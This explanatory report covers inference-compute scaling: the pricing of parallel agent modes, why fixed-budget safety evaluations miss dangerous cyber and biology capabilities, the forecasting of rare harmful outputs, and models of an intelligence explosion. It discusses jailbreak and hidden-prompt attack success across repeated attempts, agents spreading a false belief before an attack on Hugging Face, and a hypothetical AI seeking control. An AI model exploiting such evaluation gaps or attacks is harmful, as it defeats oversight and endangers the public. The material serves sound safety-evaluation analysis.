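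Roberts and colleagues fix the training and inference budgets separately, so their analysis does not determine how a developer should divide a single budget between them. By their formulas, training on D tokens takes as many calculations as generating 3D tokens, whatever the size of the model. For Gemma-7B, that is 18 trillion generated tokens. Generation would overtake training after 1.8 billion questions with one 10,000-token answer each, or after 18 million questions with 100 such answers each. Large-scale sampling therefore makes inference compute matter after far fewer questions, which strengthens the case for designing a model with it in mind.

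### How companies sell parallel instances

One way OpenAI has sold extra compute is as a separate, more expensive model. According to Brave New Coin, GPT-5.5 cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, while GPT-5.5 Pro cost $30 and $180. Six times the price buys more compute for each answer, but readers can't tell from the price how many instances run or for how long.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, has an ultra mode that runs four agents in parallel by default. OpenAI also tested 16 agents on two benchmarks. Developers who use the API pay for the tokens of every agent. If each agent writes 20,000 tokens, the output alone costs the following at launch prices.

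| Arrangement | Output cost |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, one agent | $0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, four agents | $2.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 agents | $9.60 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, one answer of 20,000 tokens | $3.60 |

Ultra mode raised Sol's score from 90.4% to 92.2% on BrowseComp and from 71.2% to 74.3% on SEC-Bench Pro, a test of finding and proving security flaws. If ultra used four times the tokens, the three extra agents in the table would cost $1.80 per task, or about $100 per additional correct answer on BrowseComp and $58 on SEC-Bench Pro. For most questions, that is worth paying only if the user also values the time saved. OpenAI presents ultra as both better and faster, but it estimated the speeds by simulation.

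By October, Sol's price had changed to $4 for input and $20 for output, according to Future AGI, although CloudZero describes this as a promotion that OpenAI guaranteed only until 21 November. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, costs $10 for input and $50 for output, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. At Sol's promotional price, one Astra attempt costs as much as two and a half Sol attempts of the same length. OpenAI says it trained Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries, which would narrow the gap. Astra also has a Pro version, and AI2SQL's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* reports that Pro, Business and Enterprise customers get a larger allowance of it.

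Many customers never see a price per attempt. In ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for office tasks, ultra mode came with the Pro and Enterprise plans, and in the coding tool Codex it came with Plus and higher plans. Four agents cost a subscriber no more than one until the allowance runs out, so the rule for when to stop adding instances gives the wrong answer unless the subscriber assigns a monetary value to the allowance. OpenAI still pays for every agent, and its plan limits partly restrain use, as a price would.

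## Safety testing when ability depends on the number of copies

Before developers release a model, they test whether it could help someone cause serious harm, for example by attacking computer networks or making a biological weapon. OpenAI rates the results under its Preparedness Framework, which has levels such as High and Critical and requires stronger safeguards at higher levels. The results depend on how many tokens and attempts the testers allow, and customers can buy more of both after release.

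### One score for one budget

A single benchmark score described early language models fairly well, because users could do little to improve on it. In *A Single Number Doesn't Make Sense Anymore*, an interview published by The Transcript Desk, Noam Brown and his interviewer, Francois Chaubard, discuss what has changed. Combining a thousand GPT-3 queries did not give much more intelligent results than a single query. Today a developer could test a model with inference capped at $10, and a customer could then write software that combines many queries and spends $1,000 or $1 million on one problem. That customer in effect has a more capable model than the one the developer tested.

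According to Brown's Stanford slides, safety evaluations typically run on budgets below $100, while a state could easily spend $10 million, 100,000 times as much. In his 2026 ICML talk, he proposed reporting performance as a curve against compute and having laboratories revise their preparedness frameworks to account for realistic high-compute use.

The horizontal axis of such a curve can be tokens, cost or time. Tokens work well for comparing methods on one model, and cost works well for comparing models with different prices. Only elapsed time shows the speed gained by running copies side by side. A curve plotted against the length of a single run leaves out the number of runs, so a complete evaluation needs both.

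Most current thresholds don't specify a budget. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. Neither condition includes a cost limit or a number of attempts, so it is unclear whether an attack that works once in 10,000 runs would count. Under Brown's proposal, a threshold might add "for less than $1 million of inference" (a hypothetical figure).

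### Longer runs and more runs

The most systematic measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with far more tokens than usual. It also included earlier data from two sets of hacking tasks, bringing the total to 12 models. The software compacted a model's context when it filled up. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run, and a run counted as a success if any answer was correct, so the scores measure coverage. In half the runs on the five main benchmarks, the model was also told whether each answer was right.

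The second and third columns of the table give token limits per run, and the fourth gives the average percentage-point gain from the higher limit. The last two columns compare one long run with ten runs that together use the same number of tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual limit | Limit in the study | Gain | One long run | Ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
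| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software bugs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the starting point was already high, with some published tests allowing many millions of tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these benchmarks by about 25%. The FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems, and the gains differed widely between models.

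A fixed budget understates the ability of newer models more than that of older ones. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most of the later ones kept improving at larger budgets. Across the benchmarks, newer models solved harder tasks and, except on HealthBench, solved them more consistently, though they did not always use fewer tokens.

AISI found the same effect in the trend over time on its own hacking tasks. A model's time horizon here is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that it completes 80% of the time. The best current models have a horizon of about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the past year, the trend is also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If the horizon doubled every five months at the smaller budget, it would double about every three months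 at the larger one.

In newer models, most of the ability that small tests miss comes from longer runs rather than more runs. On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting a fixed budget among ten runs, though each trend rests on only six models. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models covered fewer problems with ten shorter runs than with one long run. But McFadyen and colleagues held the total budget fixed, and someone with more money can run many copies at full length.

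### A rare success in a small test

Suppose a model completes a dangerous task once in 1,000 attempts on average. The chance of no success in 100 test runs is 0.999^100, or about 90%, so most testers would record a score of zero. By the coverage formula, the chance of at least one success in 5,000 attempts is about 99%.

Showing that a user is unlikely to succeed in many attempts takes far more test attempts than the user would make. After 100 failures in a row, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is still about 3%, and at that rate at least one of 5,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. If testers want 95% confidence that 5,000 attempts have at most a 5% chance of producing a success, they need to show that the success rate is below about 1 in 97,000, which takes about 292,000 failures in a row. That is 58 times the 5,000 attempts, and the ratio is nearly the same for any large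 number of attempts.

Common scoring rules make it harder to see abilities that depend on running many copies. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only if at least two of five runs solved it, to exclude lucky successes. This is sensible for comparing models, but a user with thousands of copies can make enough attempts to get a lucky success. A task that a model solves 10% of the time passes the rule only 8% of the time, but the chance that at least one of 50 attempts solves it is above 99%.

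In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. The table shows the lowest success rate per run at which a given budget has a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

| Budget | Runs at $10 each | Lowest success rate per run |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10 | 26% |
| $10,000 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
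| $1 million | 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 |
| $10 million | 1 million | 1 in 330,000 |

The first and last rows are the two budgets that Brown compares. The calculation assumes that a failed attempt has no consequence beyond the tokens it uses. This is true when attackers work on a copy of a program in their own laboratory, but a failed attack on a live network may alert defenders, who can then block the remaining attempts. The attacker also has to recognise a success, which is easy when a program either opens or does not, and much harder for a biological protocol that someone would have to try in a laboratory.

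### Forecasting from few samples

Evaluators can't run 292,000 long attempts at every dangerous task, so they look for ways to extrapolate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, studied a related problem, which is how a developer can use tests on a few hundred or a thousand requests to predict whether any of 100,000 similar requests would draw a harmful answer from a model.

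The first step is to measure each request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the harmful behaviour. A safe answer in one test doesn't mean this probability is zero. If the harmful answer is one specific sentence, multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each token in it gives the probability of the whole sentence. This takes one pass through the model and works even for answers too unlikely to appear in sampling.

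Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests a simple pattern for large n:

−ln Q(n) = K · n^(−c)

K and c are constants, which the researchers fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose the worst request in 100 produces the harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the worst in 1,000 produces it once in 1,000 tries. The left-hand side then falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. It falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests, so the worst request in 10,000 would produce the harmful answer in 0.56% of tries and the worst in 100,000 would produce it in 2.1%.

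Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and made forecasts for up to 90,000 requests. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, the prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. The average error over all settings was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests.

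The forecast depends on the assumption that test requests come from the same population as real ones. An attacker who studies the refusals and changes tactics breaks that assumption. The method also relies on only ten data points, and the researchers checked it only for increases of up to a thousandfold in the number of requests, whereas deployed models answer billions.

It also forecasts a different quantity from the one in the 5,000-attempt example, where the task stays the same and the unknown is a single success rate, so there is no curve across requests to extend. A hacking run of 50 million tokens has no single target sentence whose probability testers could calculate from the model, so they have to count successes. When every count is zero, the Beta distribution that researchers fit to benchmark results cannot determine the success rate either, because any sufficiently small rate fits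 the data.

Short tests can also miss abilities that appear only in longer runs. Completing The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested completed it on fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded only failures. AISI says it is still developing ways to use low-budget runs to forecast results at high budgets. For agents that work for months, the only way to know for sure how one behaves after a month is to run it for a month, according to Brown's slides.

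### How developers test parallel settings

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it did not repeat its safety evaluations for the Pro setting, which runs the same model with parallel compute. It considered the ordinary version's results a strong proxy for Pro's. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) generally takes the same approach but adds separate tests where the company judged that the Pro setting could materially change the risk or the safeguards needed.

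In those tests, GPT-5.5 scored below the experts' 80% on questions about the practical, unwritten knowledge involved in making biological weapons when refusals were excluded, and Pro scored 81.67%. On a set of biochemistry tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32%, its predecessor scored 30.97%, and Pro scored 39.26%. OpenAI had decided in advance that a jump of 30% would need further investigation, and Pro's score was 8.29 points above the predecessor's. The expert comparison did not change the model's rating either, because OpenAI already treated GPT-5.5 as High in biology. For a model just below a threshold, the same difference could decide which safeguards apply.

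Some of the card's cybersecurity tests already measure coverage. On simulated networks, a scenario counts as passed if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts would pass the scenario 56% of the time, and one that succeeds on 1% would pass 15% of the time. Chance matters a lot with so few attempts. In AISI's test of the same model, GPT-5.5, it completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, but a model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten 35% of the time.

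To test whether GPT-5.5 reached the Critical level, OpenAI ran it for days on widely used, well-protected software, with many parallel lines of investigation. The model found credible flaws but did not build a complete working attack. According to OpenAI, the main obstacle was judging which leads deserved more work, not the breadth of the search. If so, more copies searching in the same way would have helped less than a better model.

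Five months later, GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies Brown's curve to safeguards by plotting resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, against the attacker's number of attempts. When the attacker has n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

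An average per attempt looks much more reassuring than the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. Astra resisted 99.79% of a set of attacks hidden in websites and documents, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attack had the same 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 330 tries, and an 88% chance after 1,000. Some attacks work far better than others, so the actual chance depends on which ones the attacker repeats.

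In most of these tests, the copies don't interact. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face came partly from a false belief that OpenAI agents passed to one another on a message board. A test that runs one copy at a time would miss this kind of group failure because it has no message board. OpenAI has since tightened its controls on training and evaluation.

### Who can run many copies

The developer can run the most copies, and usually does so before anyone else has access. After release, any paying customer can write a program that sends the same task thousands of times, whether or not the product has a parallel mode. Short attempts are cheap. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, one programming attempt by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.013, so 5,000 attempts would cost $65.

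A company that serves its own model can still limit and monitor this use. OpenAI monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, and the model refuses more requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk. A careful attacker could spread attempts over many accounts, but each account gives the company another chance to notice the attacker.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so no company controls how others run it. Anyone who owns or rents enough chips can choose the number of copies, and the developer cannot see the attempts, cap them or withdraw the model. The relevant budget for a safety test is therefore the largest that anyone will be able to afford while the model is still in use, including after prices fall.

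### Ord's argument and the cost of misuse

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford, argues that this kind of scaling changes AI governance because it changes who pays for improvements and when. He made the argument in an essay for Forethought and a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. A developer pays for a larger training run once, although the resulting model also costs somewhat more to use. If the same improvement comes from inference, users pay for it every time. Ord estimates that replacing a tenfold increase in pre-training, the main stage of training, requires ten times the compute at every use.

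Each early GPT generation used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. Gaining two generations' worth of ability from inference alone would make each use 10,000 times as expensive, so a system that might have cost $1 an hour would cost $10,000. Powerful AI would then spread through society as prices fell, instead of on the day a training run ended. For a few years, researchers could study systems that almost nobody could afford. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord, concluded that an early superhuman system that wanted to seize control would not find enough compute in the world to run the copies it needed, and Ord agreed. But the best systems would go only to those who could pay.

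The same reasoning suggests that the cost of parallelism limits misuse, and the shape of the scaling curves partly supports this. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, Ord warns that people misread charts of inference scaling, where a straight line on a logarithmic axis means that each equal gain costs several times as much as the last. In AISI's hacking results, every doubling of the token budget gives roughly the same gain, so an attacker who needs several more doublings soon faces a very large bill.

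For many tasks, though, the cost is still low. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. At $10 a run, a 30% success rate means about $33 per success. Even if a model succeeds only once in 1,000 runs, each success costs about $10,000, which is within reach of a criminal group and trivial for a state. Cost is a barrier to efforts on the scale of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, which probably cost millions of dollars, but the most dangerous attackers are among those best able to pay.

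Events since 2025 also weaken Ord's premise that gains would come mainly from inference. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, up from High for GPT-5.5, although Astra costs less than twice as much per output token. Customers therefore got much of the new ability from the model itself, without a 100-fold increase in the price of using it.

Brown agrees with Ord that expensive runs give an early view of capabilities that will later be cheap. He suggests in his slides that a capability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year, and that developers can prepare in the meantime. This 10,000-fold fall is better read as an illustration than a forecast. The slower prices fall, the more time there is to prepare, but only if someone pays for the expensive test first. AISI now evaluates the latest models with more than 100 million tokens per task and is trying to define a minimum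 informative budget, the point at which more compute no longer lets a model complete new tasks.

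## Many AI copies working on AI research

AI companies can use copies of their models to do AI research. If the copies speed up research, the companies get a better model sooner and can use it for further research. Software improvements also reduce the compute each copy needs, so the same chips can run more copies.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how much research one company's chips could do in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* OpenAI can generate around 10 trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which they treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million if the token count is off by a factor of ten either way. At 54 tokens a second, an instance writes 500,000 tokens in about 2.6 hours,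 so the work of 20 million researchers would take roughly 2.1 million instances running around the clock.

Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, so even the low figure is a huge increase. But that figure depends on models being as good as expert researchers and costing no more to run than today's, and OpenAI now uses most of those chips for customers and other work. The number of copies also doesn't show how much faster research would go, because a million researchers don't make discoveries a million times as fast as one.

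### The parallelisation exponent

Economists describe the loss from working side by side with an exponent, λ:

effective workers = N^λ

N is the number of workers. At λ = 1, no effort is lost. Below 1, some is lost because workers duplicate one another's work or wait for one another, which economists call "stepping on toes".

| Workers | Effective workers at λ = 0.5 | Effective workers at λ = 0.7 |
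|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 100 | about 630 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | about 15,800 |

A team of N agents finishes N^λ times as fast as one agent and does N^(1−λ) times as much total work. With 100 agents and λ = 0.5, the job takes a tenth of the time and uses ten times as many tokens. At λ = 0.7, it takes about a twenty-fifth of the time and uses about four times as many tokens. Each tenfold increase in agents multiplies the speed by the same factor, regardless of the starting number.

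### Ord's estimate

Toby Ord estimates that teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents have a λ between 0.5 and 0.7, according to Understanding AI. His method is to compare the tokens that a team and a single agent need to reach the same performance. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, quotes one of the comparisons. A team of four needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent, so each member wrote half as many as the lone agent and the team could in theory finish in half the time. Four agents therefore counted as two:

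4^λ = 2, so λ = 0.5

At λ = 0.7, four agents would work 2.6 times as fast as one and use 1.5 times as many tokens for the same work. Ord notes that his range matches economists' estimates for human teams. In Anthropic's test, three agents reached the same score 1.8 times as fast as one, which gives λ = 0.53 by the same calculation.

The weakest part of the estimate is its extrapolation from four agents to 10,000, which assumes that λ stays constant as the team grows. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, enlarging one team from 64 to 100 agents lowered its score on all four tasks, so λ can't have been constant there. A research laboratory could avoid this by running many small teams on different questions, but then λ would depend on how much the questions overlap.

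The comparison also requires a performance level that the lone agent can reach. If a team solves a problem that one agent never solves, however many tokens that agent uses, the formula gives no value for λ. Tokens measure only part of the elapsed time, since agents also wait for programs to run.

The exponent may rise as developers get better at training models for teamwork. Understanding AI adds that research suits teams in one respect, because Park and colleagues found that teams help most on long tasks where agents can check their progress. In a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord said that AI improving itself probably wouldn't cause an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop that compresses years of AI progress into months, though he found one credible. Clark writes that the estimate for teams makes an explosion more likely, and quotes Ord as saying he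 had hoped for a lower λ.

### Returns to research effort

The argument for an explosion has to overcome ideas getting harder to find. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who are also among Chan's co-authors, set out the argument in a 2025 paper for Forethought. In their illustrative model, as Naam describes it, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers (λ = 1). More efficient AI lets the same hardware run more researchers, while each further improvement takes more work.

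Chan and colleagues write this as a formula. If A is the quality of the software and E is the effective amount of research labour, then

rate of improvement = A^(1−β) · E^λ

where β measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, they assume that E grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers on the same chips. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, every improvement speeds up the next one, and if it is smaller, progress slows down. The ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort, therefore has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate.

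Using Ho and Whitfill's estimates from the history of three areas of AI research, Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Doubling the research labour would then raise the rate of improvement 2.6 times. They start from a doubling of software efficiency every 4.5 months. Each further doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, and progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

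A λ of 1.40 means that researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way, which conflicts with Ord's 0.5 to 0.7. The effect of a lower λ depends on whether it applies only to AI copies. Under steady growth, the formula requires λ times the growth rate of labour to equal β times the growth rate of software, so historical growth rates determine only the ratio r = λ/β. If human researchers also had a λ of 0.6, β must have been lower too.

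| Case | λ | β | r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues' averages | 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months |
| Lower λ for humans and AI alike | 0.60 | 0.43 | 1.39 | 89% | 37 months |
| Lower λ for AI copies only | 0.60 | 1.01 | 0.59 | 133% | never |

Ord's finding that agents lose about as much as human teams therefore fits the middle row better than the last. A loss of that size delays the acceleration but doesn't prevent it. If AI copies lost much more than human researchers do, for example because copies of one model have the same ideas, r could fall below 1.

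The estimates of r are very uncertain. The 90% intervals for the three areas run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so two of them include values below 1. Computing power grew along with the research workforce during those years, so some gains attributed to researchers may have come from larger computers. That would make r too high for a fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues also list reasons r could be too low. For example, most estimates leave out improvements made after pre-training. Economists have tested this type of formula on workforces that grew by a few percent a year, not ones that double in months.

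The calculation breaks down if extended far enough, because with Chan and colleagues' numbers all future doublings would take about 19 months in total, making software infinitely good. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can become infinite in this way only if the time for one round of improvement shrinks rapidly towards zero. The ninth doubling in the calculation would take about 16 days, while a large training run can take three months or more. Developers can shorten a round by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how far that can go. Growth could still be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time, a possibility that Ord thinks researchers have neglected.

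The type of improvement also matters. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes software that does the same work with less computing power from software that can do new kinds of work. Only efficiency gains let more copies run, so they have the same role as population growth in theories of economic growth. Without them, progress in capability cannot keep accelerating. But efficiency gains alone aren't enough, because the tasks that AI does badly would take up a growing share of the cost of research and eventually determine how fast it proceeds.

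### Naam's case for weaker returns

Naam thinks experiments with agents show far weaker returns than any of these models assume. He ranks returns by how much the input must grow to double the output. With a power law, an exponent of 0.5 means four times the input, 0.2 means 32 times and 0.1 means 1,024 times. Logarithmic returns are weaker still, since every tenfold increase in input adds the same amount of output. He classes the clearest results on larger teams as logarithmic or even weaker, with each tenfold increase adding less than the one before in the weaker case.

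Logarithmic returns to running more copies would stop an intelligence explosion. If research output were proportional to the logarithm of the number of copies, going from 1 million copies to 10 million would raise it by a sixth, and going from 10 million to 100 million would raise it by only a seventh. These percentage gains keep shrinking, while each doubling of software efficiency takes a fixed percentage more research than the last, so progress would eventually slow.

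However, a logarithmic benchmark curve doesn't imply logarithmic returns in this sense, because the score itself may rise slowly with effort. Suppose a single agent gains 10 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, and agents work together with λ = 0.6.

| Agents | Effective agents | Points gained |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 100 | 16 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 251 | 24 |

The points alone form a logarithmic curve, although the number of effective agents follows a power law. Ord's method avoids this problem by comparing teams with a lone agent at the same score. Scores capped at 100% also have to flatten eventually. The stronger evidence for Naam is that some teams' curves flatten when a lone agent with more time could still improve, and others fall as the team grows.

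Naam has another argument that doesn't depend on benchmarks. OpenAI's researchers each used 124 times as many tokens as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments, which as a power law gives an exponent of about 0.1. This number is hard to interpret, because researchers also use tokens for other work and the experiment count doesn't reflect how well chosen the experiments were. It may also reflect a shortage of chips to run experiments on.

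He tentatively estimates that the current feedback loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. He also doubts that more agents will produce the conceptual breakthroughs he expects an explosion to require.

### Research output and experiments

Benchmarks are a poor guide to research output because someone else has chosen the problem and decided how to recognise a solution. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues tried to test the parts of research that benchmarks leave out. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, chips and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The researchers who wrote the papers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

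The reasons for the failures suggest that more copies would have helped little. The agents misjudged what would be worth publishing, gave up on bad directions too late or ineffectively, and responded unimaginatively to flaws in the research design. If all copies of a model misjudge a question in the same way, running 100 of them mostly produces 100 versions of the same bad paper. Choosing the best one also requires the judgement about publishable work that the agents lacked. Two papers are a small sample, but the work is closer to actual research than the tasks behind most estimates of λ.

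Some of these weaknesses may come from training. *My picture of the present in AI* reports that models behave badly in systems with very large amounts of inference compute because their reinforcement learning wasn't designed for such systems. They convince themselves that something is impossible, or give sub-agents overly specific instructions based on guesses. Most developers have only recently begun to train models for teamwork, so measurements from 2026 may understate what later teams of models can do.

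Better teamwork wouldn't remove the need for experiments. Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 chips for research and a typical experiment takes 1,000 chip-hours. If every chip runs experiments, the laboratory can do 2,400 a day, whether 1,000 or 1 million agents design them. If it uses half the chips to run agents, it can do only 1,200. More agents can choose better experiments, design ones that need less compute or learn more from the results, but past some point a chip contributes more by running an experiment than by running another agent.

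Chan and colleagues consider this one of the main uncertainties. The limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms wouldn't help, because they reduce the compute needed for both by the same factor. The obstacle is much weaker if researchers can learn enough from small experiments. They already extrapolate from small models to large ones in some cases, but nobody knows how well this will work for new methods at ever larger scales.

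Other work can be a bottleneck too. A discussion of an essay by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes an extreme case for programming. Suppose researchers spend half their time on code, and nothing can replace the other half. Even if code took no time to write, they could at most double their research by moving all their time to the other work, and they would need only twice as much code. A company whose code output has grown many times over has therefore either produced a lot of code that contributes little, or found that the other work was not such a strict bottleneck. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

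### Speed-ups inside the laboratories

METR has made the most detailed outside measurement of how much AI speeds up AI research. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, its researchers examined Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

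A narrower calculation by METR, using Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, gives a speed-up of 1.9 times since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it previously would have in two. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its model Haiku 5.5, and METR's is higher because it includes unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR attributes around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

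That does not measure λ, because it combines the effects of better models, more instances and new ways of working, and the staff used AI mainly as an assistant. If a larger workforce were the only cause, doubling the pace would take four times as many researchers at λ = 0.5 and 2.7 times as many at λ = 0.7. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and one person's productivity is not the speed of a whole company.

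METR's own figure also has weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other tasks, and progress in the comparison years may have been unusually slow. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster. He agrees with many of the conclusions, including that AI speeds up the company's research by an amount that is hard to determine.

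The researchers saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress from accelerating over the next 12 months. They said they had little confidence in this conclusion because their understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions cover this analysis too. He considers the report a sign that AI may be less than a year from improving itself without human help. His forecast assumes that a recent trend will continue in a straight line, and the report found that most of the gain still came from AI assisting people. But the measured speed-up was larger than some specialists had expected, including Ryan Greenblatt, who had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

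Noam Brown thinks a hundredfold speed-up of AI research is not coming any time soon, but he doesn't rule out a threefold one. The parallelisation exponent λ alone would allow much more. If a company with 5,000 researchers added 20 million equally good AI researchers, its workforce would grow about 4,000 times, for a speed-up of 63 times at λ = 0.5 and about 330 times at λ = 0.7. Brown's view is plausible because today's AI copies are not as good as the human researchers, and because adding agents does not shorten a week-long experiment to an hour.
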